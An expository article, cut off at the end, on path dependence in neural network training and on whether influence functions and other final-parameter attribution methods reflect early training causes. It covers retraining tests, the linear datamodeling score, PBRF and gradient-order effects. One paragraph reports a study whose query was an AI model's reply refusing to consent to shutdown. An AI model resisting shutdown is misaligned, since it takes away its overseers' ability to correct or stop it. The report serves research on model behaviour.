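# Path dependence in training and the reliability of local counterfactual explanations

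## What are path dependence and local counterfactual explanations?

In machine learning, path dependence is the degree to which a trained model depends on the route its training took, as well as on the data set and the training recipe. A counterfactual explanation is a claim about what a model would have done if its training data had been different, for example that it would have answered a question correctly if forty particular documents had been left out. Many methods that produce these explanations are local, meaning that they calculate the effect of a very small change and extrapolate from it, usually from the finished model alone. If something early in training caused the model's behaviour, a calculation based only on the finished model may miss it.

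### Training and its random choices

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For a language model it is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent: the gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and every step moves the parameters a little way downhill. A gradient over the whole data set would cost too much at each step, so engineers use a small batch of examples instead. In the notation of Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, one step is

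$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(z_{ki},\theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters at step $k$, $B$ for the number of examples in the batch, $z_{ki}$ for the $i$-th of them, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta_k$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Training involves two main random choices, the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. A seed is the number that fixes these choices. A training run is one execution of the recipe, with its own starting parameters and data order, and checkpoints are the copies of the parameters that engineers save during the run. Bae and colleagues write the final parameters as $\theta^s(\mathcal{S};\lambda,\xi)$, a function of the data $\mathcal{S}$, the settings of the recipe $\lambda$ and the random choices $\xi$. Much of the research on path dependence is about how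 much $\xi$ matters.

A model with a single parameter shows why the order of training examples can matter. Suppose one example pulls the parameter towards 1 and another towards −1, each with a loss of half the squared distance, and let the learning rate be 0.5. Starting from 0, a step on the first example moves the parameter to 0.5, and a step on the second then moves it to −0.25. In the opposite order, the parameter ends at +0.25. The last example has more influence in both cases. But if training keeps cycling through both examples with ever smaller steps, either order ends at 0, the minimum of the combined loss.

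Classical theory mostly deals with cases where the path of training doesn't affect the result. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out that the traditional analysis assumes that the order of the data has no effect. The assumption holds when the loss is strongly convex, shaped roughly like a bowl with one lowest point, and training runs until it converges. Neural networks don't have a strongly convex loss, and large language models are often trained on each example only once.

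### Counterfactual claims and their test

The direct test of a counterfactual claim about one example is leave-one-out retraining: train again without the example and measure how the behaviour changes. Let $f(z_q,\theta)$ be the behaviour of interest on a query $z_q$, for instance the margin by which the model prefers the right answer. The leave-one-out score of a training example $z_m$ is then

$$f\big(z_q,\theta(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{z_m\})\big) - f\big(z_q,\theta(\mathcal{D})\big)$$

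with $\mathcal{D}$ the full data set. Computing it for every example takes one retraining per example, which is out of the question for a large model. Data attribution, the business of assigning a model's behaviour to the training examples that affected it, consists largely of attempts to estimate such scores more cheaply.

When training is random, the two models in the formula may differ because of the random seed as well as the missing example. One way to isolate the example's effect is to train many times with it and many times without it, then compare the averages. This measures the example's effect on what the recipe produces on average. The other way is to hold the run fixed. Wang and colleagues keep the same starting parameters and the same sequence of batches, delete the example from the step at which it appeared, and let the rest of training proceed. This measures the example's effect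 on that run. The two results can differ, and a person who wants to know why one particular model behaves badly will usually want the result for that model's own run.

Both require retraining the model. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish three levels of access. An investigator may be able to rerun the training algorithm, may have only checkpoints and other records of the run, or may have only the final model. People who download a published model are usually in the last position. Retraining would measure an example's contribution, meaning what it did during training. Wei and colleagues argue that investigators who have only the final model must ask a different question, about the model's sensitivity, meaning how it would respond to the example now.

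### The linear datamodeling score

Removing one example from a large data set usually changes a model less than changing the seed does, so researchers tend to test attribution methods on bigger removals. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). An attribution method gives every training example a score, and the sum of the scores in a subset predicts how a model trained on that subset will behave. Researchers then train models on many random subsets and compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the outcomes. A correlation of 1 means that the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that its ranking was no better than chance.

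Park and colleagues add up the scores of the examples they keep. Subtracting the scores of the removed examples from the total gives the same ranking, and removal is easier to picture. In the invented example below, the model is retrained five times, each time without a different subset, and the numbers are changes in its margin for the right answer. Rank 1 is the largest drop.

| Removed subset | Predicted change (rank) | Actual change, average of many seeds (rank) | Actual change, one seed (rank) |
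|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 (1) | −2.0 (2) | −0.7 (3) |
| B | −0.30 (2) | −2.4 (1) | −2.6 (1) |
| C | −0.20 (3) | −0.9 (3) | −2.1 (2) |
| D | −0.10 (4) | +0.3 (5) | +0.4 (5) |
| E | +0.05 (5) | −0.1 (4) | −0.2 (4) |

The ranks differ from those of the averages by one place for A, B, D and E, so the squared differences sum to 4. With five items, the rank correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2/120$, where $d$ is the difference in rank, which gives 0.8. This score is high even though the method underestimated the drops from A, B and C by a factor of four or more and got the direction wrong for D and E. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a rank correlation does not measure whether the predicted changes have the right size.

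The same paper identifies a second weakness, which is that adding up individual scores misses joint effects. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both erases the fact. Each document then scores zero, so the sum wrongly predicts that removing both has no effect. On one task with twelve groups of training data, the paper's own method had a rank correlation of 0.164 when it predicted each subset's outcome directly, but its LDS, which is based on summed individual scores, was 0.031.

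The last column of the table shows the result of a single retraining per subset. The predictions are the same, but the score drops to 0.6 because the seed changed the outputs for A and C. Researchers therefore average the outputs over several retrainings. In *Datamodels* (2022), the work on which the LDS is based, Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 models on the same subset to estimate its true output. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each one between 5 and 100 times.

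The amount of retraining noise to average away depends on the task. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured the ratio of the variance from retraining randomness to the variance from the choice of subset. For the median query, the ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Retraining noise multiplies the measured correlation by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is this ratio and $R$ is the number of retrainings per subset. This formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. At the image classifier's ratio, a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with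 five.

That variance between runs is a nuisance for someone evaluating attribution methods, but it is what someone studying path dependence wants to understand. On CIFAR-10, randomness in training changed a typical output more than the choice of training data did, and the LDS averages out this randomness. A method could therefore have a perfect LDS without explaining anything about why one run differed from others with the same setup.

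### Two senses of "local"

Attribution methods that avoid retraining are local, and the word covers two different approximations.

One concerns the weight of a training example. Bae and colleagues give the example a weight of $1+\epsilon$ in the loss, so that $\epsilon = 0$ is the original training and $\epsilon = -1$ is removal. The method finds the rate at which the outcome changes with $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ and extrapolates linearly to $\epsilon = -1$. If lowering the weight by one per cent would reduce the margin by 0.002, the predicted reduction from removal is 0.2. This estimate may be inaccurate because $\epsilon = -1$ is far from the point where the rate was calculated.

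The other approximation concerns the parameters. Wei and colleagues show that a family of methods replaces the true loss with a simpler function, built from the loss's slope at the final parameters and sometimes also its curvature there, which is given by the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). This function is accurate only near the final parameters, so these methods assume that the change in the data would move the parameters only a short distance.

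A method can be local in weight without being local in parameters. Unrolled differentiation considers a tiny change in an example's weight, but follows the effect of that change through the recorded steps of the run, however far the parameters moved. The influence function is local in both ways. It uses gradients and the Hessian at the final parameters to estimate the effect of removing an example. It is the main example of a final-parameter explanation, an attribution that can be computed from the finished model alone.

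### High and low path dependence

The forum post *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* likens path dependence to the butterfly effect, with small changes in how a model trains leading to big differences in how it performs. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) gives the fullest account, defining path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. It describes two extremes in terms of circuits, which are groups of network components that together carry out one piece of computation. Under maximum path dependence, the circuits that form early differ from run to run, survive to the end and largely decide the outcome, so predicting the final model requires reasoning through the order in which it learned things. Under minimum path dependence, all runs end up much alike, new circuits often displace old ones,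 and a model's high-level properties may change drastically late in training.

Three proposed mechanisms would make path dependence high. First, a task may allow several ontologies, or ways of dividing it into concepts, each stable once it is in place. Second, an early feature may keep alternatives from developing, because when the network already handles a case well, the loss and gradient on that case are small. Third, some features consist of a long chain of parts that are useless until all of them are in place, which makes these features hard for gradient descent to build.

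There are also reasons to think training may not be very path-dependent. A late reorganisation may wipe out the early circuits, as may happen in grokking, where a network generalises long after fitting its training data. The correct ontology may be overdetermined, so that training reaches it from almost any starting point. Or low-loss paths between dissimilar-looking solutions may be so common that training seldom gets stuck at one solution.

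These mechanisms can combine in misleading ways. In one of Hebbar and Hubinger's sketches, two features exclude each other and an early event determines which one forms, so inspecting the model halfway through training shows how it will turn out. In another, the model looks the same at the halfway point, but a later component destroys both features. Hebbar and Hubinger divide path dependence into eight strands, including variance between runs, sensitivity to early interventions and the survival of circuits. They suspect that the strands are correlated but don't prove it, and they take no position on whether real training is closer to the high or the low extreme. They also leave open how two simpler measures relate: how well a model halfway through training predicts the finished one, and how well one run predicts another. A training recipe could do well on both if every run learned the same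 circuits early and kept them.

Commenters on the post disagreed, partly about what "path dependence" means. One would have bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures because results replicate. Another offered to take the bet and described a small experiment in which a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, learned to separate points in a toy data set. Training with an L1 regulariser, a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters, produced a different boundary from training without one. When the commenter applied the penalty for only about the first 100 steps, the network settled on a third boundary and kept it for at least 5,000 further steps. This single toy experiment shows that a brief early event can have a lasting effect, but not how often that happens.

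The same commenter also argued that replication proves little. Even if all but one in $10^{15}$ random starts led to the same final model, a simple nudge early in training might still reliably produce the rare alternative. The first commenter accepted this possibility but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes practically no difference across the recipe's ordinary randomness.

Both usages are coherent, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. No feasible number of seeds would produce an outcome with odds of one in $10^{15}$, so even if every run agrees, a deliberate intervention might still lead to a different result. The wider usage is more helpful for explaining behaviour, because the cause in question may well be an intervention. Robert Kirk, another commenter, doubted that there was one answer for all of machine learning and suggested asking about each training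 process separately, and Hubinger agreed. Kirk added that low path dependence is harder to establish than high path dependence, since it requires showing that two models behave equivalently on practically all inputs.

The central question is when an explanation computed from the final parameters can recover a cause that occurred during training. The answer may differ between seeds, data order and early events, so each of these sources of path dependence needs its own evidence. Ordinary seed comparisons change both the starting parameters and the shuffle, so separating their effects requires holding one fixed while varying the other. Random shuffles all mix the data thoroughly, so agreement between runs with different shuffles is weak evidence about the effect of a curriculum, a deliberate schedule that puts all of one kind of material first. To test an early event, an experimenter has to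 cause it, restore normal training, and check whether the difference remains at the end.

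## What does an explanation computed from the final parameters measure?

The influence function is the main example of a final-parameter explanation. It comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel described it in 1974 as a measure of how far one data point can shift an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning. When the loss has one minimum and training reaches it, the formula follows from a few lines of calculus. Neural networks don't meet those conditions. The formula can still be computed for them, but researchers disagree about what the result measures.

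### Deriving the formula

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $N$ training examples and $\theta^\star$ the parameters that minimise it. Give the example $z_m$ a weight of $1+\epsilon$, so that $\epsilon=-1$ removes it. The loss becomes

$$J(\theta)+\frac{\epsilon}{N}L(z_m,\theta)$$

and its minimum moves as $\epsilon$ changes. Call the moving minimum $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$. The slope is zero at a minimum, so

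$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\frac{\epsilon}{N}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0.$$

Nobody can solve this equation directly for a large model, but the implicit function theorem makes a solution unnecessary. If the Hessian $H$ of $J$ at $\theta^\star$ is invertible, meaning that the loss has no direction of zero curvature there, the theorem guarantees a single smooth curve of solutions through $\theta^\star$ for small $\epsilon$. The left-hand side stays at zero all along that curve, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon=0$ this gives

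$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}+\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

Extrapolating to $\epsilon=-1$ reverses the sign. The change in the behaviour $f$ on a query $z_q$ is then roughly the slope of $f$ times the change in the parameters:

$$f\big(z_q,\theta^\star(-1)\big)-f(z_q,\theta^\star)\approx\frac{1}{N}\nabla f(z_q,\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

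The training gradient $\nabla L$ is the example's push on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a displacement, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. The query gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much that displacement affects the behaviour.

In the one-parameter model from the previous section, one example pulls the parameter towards 1 and another pulls it towards −1. The minimum is at 0, the Hessian is 1, and the first example's gradient is −1. The formula predicts that removing this example moves the parameter to −0.5, but the true answer is −1, because only the other example remains. With 500 examples pulling each way, the predicted change from removing one that pulls towards 1 is −0.001 and the true change is −1/999, an error of about 0.1 per cent. Linear extrapolation works well here as long as no single example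 has much influence on the parameter.

### The assumptions and how networks break them

The derivation assumes that the minimum is unique, that training has converged to it, and that the Hessian is invertible.

A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima. For example, suppose a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, outputs their sum and is trained on a single example with a target of 1. Every pair with $a+b=1$ fits perfectly. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount at each step, so $a-b$ never changes. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and a run that starts at (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5). The loss, the gradient and the Hessian are the same at both endpoints. The Hessian has no inverse, because the loss stays the same when $a$ rises and $b$ falls by the same amount.

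Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that engineers usually stop training before it converges, to save money and avoid overfitting. The gradient at the stopping point isn't zero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. In those directions the inverse Hessian has the wrong sign.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the derivation works at any strict local minimum, a point with lower loss than everything around it. Uniqueness therefore matters less than many critics have supposed. The formula correctly describes how that minimum shifts, but it no longer describes retraining, because a fresh run may settle in a different basin, the region of parameter space from which training reaches a particular solution or connected set of solutions.

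### Damping and the Gauss-Newton approximation

Practitioners repair the Hessian in two ways. One is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction before inverting. The table shows how far a push of size 1 moves the parameters in each of four directions when $\lambda=0.1$.

| Curvature | Displacement without damping | Displacement with damping |
|---|---|---|
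| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 |
| −0.05 | −20 | 20 |

Damping makes almost no difference in the steep direction. In the flat direction, which has no answer without damping, the answer becomes $1/\lambda$, so it depends on the investigator's choice of $\lambda$. To rule out wrong signs, $\lambda$ must be larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature.

The Gauss-Newton approximation removes negative curvature altogether. For a model with one parameter and one output $y(\theta)$, the second derivative of the loss $\ell(y)$ is

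$$\ell''(y)\,y'(\theta)^2+\ell'(y)\,y''(\theta).$$

The approximation keeps the first term and drops the second. The first term can't be negative if the loss is a convex function of the output, and both squared error and the cross-entropy loss of language models are. The second term contains the curvature of the network itself, so dropping it amounts to treating the network's output as a linear function of its parameters. The general version of the first term is a matrix $G$, which may still have flat directions, so practitioners use it together with damping:

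$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f(z_q,\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s).$$

Here $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too big to write out for a large model. Koh and Liang used iterative methods that never form it. Grosse and colleagues instead approximated each layer's part of the matrix separately, building it from two much smaller matrices. This approximation, called EK-FAC, extended influence functions from models with 300 million parameters to models with up to 52 billion.

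One of Grosse and colleagues' queries was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages included a scene in which a crew says goodbye to the computer Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert. These results may not show where the reply came from, because Grosse and colleagues did not check their estimates against retraining. They also expected the method to miss the formation of complex circuits and large-scale rearrangements of a model's internal representations. For the rearrangements, they cited the paper that introduced grokking.

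### A response that stays close to the trained model

The reference they did use came from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), which breaks the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The warm-start gap arises because retraining starts from the original initial parameters, whereas the influence function describes movement around the trained ones. The proximity gap arises because damping penalizes distance from the trained model and retraining does not. The non-convergence gap arises if the original training stopped early, because retraining may also improve the model on everything else, which changes its outputs for reasons unrelated to the missing example. The other two parts are errors from linear extrapolation and from solving the matrix equation approximately.

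Bae, Ng and colleagues measured all five on tasks that ranged from small regressions to a two-layer language model. For logistic regression, which has a strongly convex loss, every part was small. For the neural networks, the three gaps outweighed the two errors. They concluded that the calculation is fairly accurate but estimates something other than the result of retraining. They named its real target the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the solution of

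$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\frac{\epsilon}{N}L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, replaces the ordinary training loss and penalises any change in the model's output on example $i$. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the new output and the old one, so it uses the model's earlier prediction in place of the true label. With $\epsilon=0$, the trained parameters $\theta^s$ minimise this objective by construction, even if training stopped early. With $\epsilon=-1$, minimising the objective raises the loss on $z_m$ while keeping the other predictions and the parameters close to their original values. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped Gauss-Newton formula is the exact influence function for this objective.

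To test the idea, Bae, Ng and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of several networks that classify handwritten digits. They then compared the influence function's predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
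|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations from 20 deletions are imprecise, but the contrast between the first and last columns is too large and regular to be chance. The influence function had essentially no power to predict the result of a single retraining from the original start.

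Longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) shrank all five parts. More damping reduced the two errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once widened the warm-start gap and sharply increased the linearisation error, which makes it harder to estimate the effect of a whole category of documents.

The good fit to the PBRF is weaker evidence than it looks. Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective, chosen to be closer to influence functions. A high correlation therefore shows that the calculation approximates this redefined target, but does not show that the target matters. Bae, Ng and colleagues had already argued that the PBRF serves many of the usual purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suited to explaining how a model came to be as it is, because its objective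 penalises the large departures from the trained model that a change early in training might have produced.

Researchers still use the PBRF as a benchmark. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the removal of groups of examples, evaluates its estimates against the PBRF rather than retraining. But *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) finds "no universal consensus" on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

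### Sensitivity to further training

Wei and colleagues chose a more natural reference. Start from the final model, train it some more on all the data, and separately train it some more on all the data except $z_m$. The difference in behaviour between the two resulting models is the model's sensitivity to $z_m$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[f\big(z_q,\theta^{-m}_{\xi}\big)-f\big(z_q,\theta^{\text{all}}_{\xi}\big)\Big].$$

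Both sets of parameters come from further training that begins at $\theta^s$, and $\xi$ is the random order of the data. Subtracting the second term matters because an unfinished model would change under further training anyway. Averaging over $\xi$ removes the noise from any one ordering.

If the further training is short enough for a quadratic approximation of the loss around $\theta^s$ to hold, with damping to keep the parameters nearby, we can minimise the quadratic with and without $z_m$ and take the difference. This gives the damped influence function without assuming convexity or convergence. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the formula has an extra term, because further training would move the parameters and so change the gradient of $z_m$. Existing methods omit this term. Omitting the Hessian as well reduces the formula to the dot product of the query and training gradients,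 divided by $\lambda$.

On this account, the influence function measures the model's sensitivity to an example, which can be smaller or larger than the example's contribution to training. If the model now fits an example perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero, and so is its damped influence score, however much the example changed the model during training. A document that was never in the training data contributed nothing, but it can still have a large gradient, which makes the model sensitive to it.

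Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on six data sets. They trained small networks on four tables of numerical data and a ResNet-9 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and they fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge the sentiment of sentences. They left out training examples one at a time, 100 for the tables and 50 for the other two data sets, and repeated each run of further training with 100 seeds. They scored each method by the cosine similarity between its attributions and the measured ones, where 1 is perfect agreement up to scale.

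| Method | Treatment of curvature | Agreement with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | None: dot product of the two gradients | Among the highest at first, then declines |
| Grad-Cos | None: angle between the two gradients | Generally below Grad-Dot, also declines |
| DataInf | Rough correction, layer by layer | Almost the same as Grad-Dot |
| Conjugate gradient | Damped Gauss-Newton matrix | Steady, but below the early peak of Grad-Dot |
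| LiSSA | Same matrix, different solver | Steady, but weaker on larger models |
| LiSSA-H | Full Hessian | Consistently worse than LiSSA |
| EK-FAC | Gauss-Newton matrix, layer by layer | Equal to or above LiSSA on three data sets, below it on three |
| TRAK with one model | Gauss-Newton matrix for compressed gradients | Poor |

The methods that ignore curvature were most accurate when further training was brief, and became less accurate as it continued. Influence functions kept their accuracy for longer but never matched the simpler methods at their best. The estimates agreed with further training much less for the photographs and the sentences than for the tables, and Wei and colleagues concede that on those two tasks the estimates may not resemble further training at all. A final-parameter explanation of a large network could therefore be wrong even about sensitivity. A model's sensitivity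 to an example also has no single value, because it depends on the amount of further training, and there is no agreed amount.

These experiments bear on a dispute over why Basu and colleagues concluded in 2021 that influence estimates in deep networks were fragile. One response was that they had wrongly compared the estimates with training from scratch. But according to Wei and colleagues, Basu's group continued training from the finished model, although without averaging over seeds or correcting for incomplete convergence. So the choice of comparison can't be the whole reason for the poor results.

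### A shift in the distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer the strongest defence of influence functions, because it connects these functions to retraining after all. A training recipe with random choices produces a distribution of possible models, and each training run is a draw from it. Removing an example changes the distribution. They propose predicting that change, which they call distributional data attribution, and prove that influence functions can do so under certain conditions.

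The proof uses unrolled differentiation to track an example's effect through a run. In directions where the loss curves upwards, each step shrinks the effect built up so far and, if the example is in the batch, adds a new push. If a step shrinks the old effect by 10 per cent, only about half a per cent of it is left after 50 steps. Eventually the shrinking and the pushes balance, and the effect settles at

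$$H^{+}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)+r_{\text{flat}},$$

where $\theta^\star$ is now whichever local minimum the run reached. The pseudo-inverse $H^{+}$ inverts the Hessian in the curved directions and gives zero in the flat ones. The first term is therefore the influence function, and $r_{\text{flat}}$ is a remainder that lies entirely in the flat directions.

The theorem doesn't need a convex loss or a unique minimum. It does need the following:

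- The gradients and the Hessian must be bounded and vary smoothly.
- The learning rate must shrink, but slowly enough for the run to travel any distance. A rate proportional to $1/t$ at step $t$ qualifies.
- The parameters and the tracked effect must stay bounded, and the run must end at a local minimum and not at a saddle point, where the effect would blow up.
- The example must exert no push in the flat directions at the minimum, since nothing there would counteract it.
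- The non-zero curvatures at the minima must not be arbitrarily close to zero.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps must converge reliably and quickly enough.

A second theorem reaches a similar result by treating the final parameters as a random draw from a distribution concentrated where the loss is lowest. Changing the training data changes this distribution. Among small, smooth displacements of the parameters, the one given by the influence function comes closest to turning the old distribution into the new one.

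In practice, an investigator trains the model with many seeds, computes the influence function at each run's final parameters, and shifts each model's output by the amount predicted for that model. Suppose three runs give outputs of 1, 2 and 3, and the predicted shifts from removing a training example are −1, 0 and +1. The predicted outputs are then 0, 2 and 4, which have the same mean as the originals but twice the spread.

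Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a case much like this when they trained networks to fit a curve through points. Removing the point $x_{30}$ shifted the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing $x_{31}$ shifted the average only modestly but made the runs disagree far more with one another. An attribution method that uses only averages would rank $x_{31}$ low, even though the runs agreed largely because of it. The linear datamodeling score doesn't measure changes in disagreement between runs either.

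On handwritten digits, influence functions identified training examples whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance of a measurement while barely changing its mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. But in a broader benchmark, which used random subsets of the digits and of a data set on the strength of concrete, only unrolled differentiation could predict changes in variance. This matters because ranking subsets by variance gives a very different order from ranking them by mean. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8 per cent of their members for the concrete data and 11 per cent for the digits.

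On the distributional view, the near-zero correlations with retraining that Bae, Ng and colleagues reported could also arise because the randomness of a single run hides the small effect of removing one example. With the concrete data, the leave-one-out effects predicted by unrolled differentiation had almost no correlation with the real ones in individual runs. The correlation approached 90 per cent when Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though the retrained models used different seeds from the originals. In a separate test, the correlation between the predictions of influence functions and those of unrolled differentiation reached about 90 per cent late in training. Together these results suggest that influence functions can track the average effect of removing an example in small networks trained for long enough. Someone who has only one finished model can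 compute only one of the shifts, and can't recover the distribution from it.

### What the theorems leave open about early causes

The convergence proof assumes that every batch is a fresh random draw from the whole data set, so each example is as likely to appear at step 10 as at step 10 million. The result can therefore hold even if the details of an example's early appearances lose their influence. The theorem doesn't cover a document that appears only once, near the start of a language model's training, or a curriculum, which presents examples in a planned order.

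The influence function does not account for when the model saw a document during training, so two identical copies get identical scores even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last. Bae, Lin and colleagues raise the same problem for models trained on one data set and then on another. Computing influence over the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both sets, although the second stage may have made the model forget part of the first.

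The theorems also don't cover an example that determines which of two solutions a run reaches. Suppose a run could settle in either of two basins, and one example in the first hundred steps tips it into one of them. Lowering that example's weight by a tiny amount would usually leave the run in the same basin, so the influence function describes a small shift within it. Removing the example entirely might send the run to the other basin. The theorem about low-loss distributions excludes this kind of case by assuming that the example's loss is the same at all the best solutions, so removing it can't favour one of them over another.

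The remainder $r_{\text{flat}}$ can also depend on the history of the run, and the influence function omits it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the outputs they measured barely depended on the flat directions, but they tested this on the Concrete dataset, not on a language model.

Finally, influence functions attribute behaviour only to training examples, so they miss any other cause. In the model with parameters $a$ and $b$, the starting point alone determines $a-b$. If a behaviour depended on that difference, the pseudo-inverse formula would correctly give the training example a score of zero, but the explanation would omit the starting point, which caused the behaviour.

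## Why can an early cause be missing from the final parameters?

An early training example moves the parameters, and this changes the gradients of later examples, because each gradient depends on the current parameters. The final parameters contain only the end result of this process. Different training paths can lead to the same final parameters, and an example may have been decisive on one path and irrelevant on another.

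### Two gradient steps in opposite orders

Take two batches, A and B. At the current parameters $\theta_0$ their gradients are $g_A$ and $g_B$ and their Hessians are $H_A$ and $H_B$. A step on A with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters to $\theta_0-\eta g_A$. At this new point, the gradient of B has changed by roughly its Hessian times the distance moved:

$$\nabla L_B(\theta_0-\eta g_A)\approx g_B-\eta H_B g_A.$$

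*The Order Is The Message* (2026) calls $g_B$ the content term, because it is the gradient B would have had without A, and $-\eta H_B g_A$ the entanglement term, because it depends on both batches. A step along this gradient completes the sequence:

$$\theta_{AB}\approx\theta_0-\eta g_A-\eta g_B+\eta^2H_B g_A.$$

The opposite order gives the same expression with $\eta^2H_A g_B$ at the end. Subtracting one from the other leaves

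$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}=\eta^2\,(H_B g_A-H_A g_B)+O(\eta^3),$$

where $O(\eta^3)$ is a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the learning rate. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this for steps small enough that the curvature of both losses changes smoothly along the way. The expression in brackets is a Lie bracket, the standard mathematical measure of how far two motions fail to commute, meaning that their order affects the result.

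We can check the formula on the one-parameter model from the first section. Its two examples pull towards 1 and −1, both Hessians are 1, and the gradients at $\theta_0=0$ are −1 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the formula gives $0.25\times(-1-1)=-0.5$, which is the gap between the endpoints −0.25 and +0.25. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) works through quadratic losses with any number of parameters. The order can also matter there, even if the two Hessians commute as matrices, because the losses have different minima.

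The order of one pair of steps has a small effect, and halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter. The effect grows quickly when similar batches come in blocks. If $n$ steps on A precede $n$ steps on B, the leading term is $n^2$ times as large, as long as the parameters haven't moved far. In a thorough shuffle, A comes before B about as often as after it, so most of these terms cancel.

In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tested the formula on nine language models with between 82 million and 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of steps in both orders and compared the measured gap with the predicted one. When they used the same batches for the prediction and the steps, the median ratio of measured to predicted gap was 1.002. The learning rate at which order began to matter varied about a thousandfold between models and pairs of tasks.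 The bracket did not predict the results when they calculated it on one sample of data, trained on a second and measured performance on a third. The formula therefore describes particular batches very well, but it may not show which kind of data should come first. Its accuracy also falls with more steps. When Sweeney used it to predict the better order for instruction tuning, it was right for 98.1 per cent of pairs after one step on each data set and 73.1 per cent after 20.

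The $\eta^2$ result applies to plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) shows that this memory produces an order effect proportional to $\eta$ rather than $\eta^2$. Momentum, a simpler method with one running average, shows why. Suppose each step follows an average made up of 90 per cent old average and 10 per cent new gradient. After two steps, the first batch has contributed $0.1+0.09=0.19$ of its gradient and the second only 0.1, so swapping the batches changes the parameters even if neither gradient changes. Later steps add more of both contributions, but the run ends before either is complete. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) follows a batch's effect by tracking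 the running averages together with the parameters, but the finished model's parameters do not include those averages.

### Removing an example from one run

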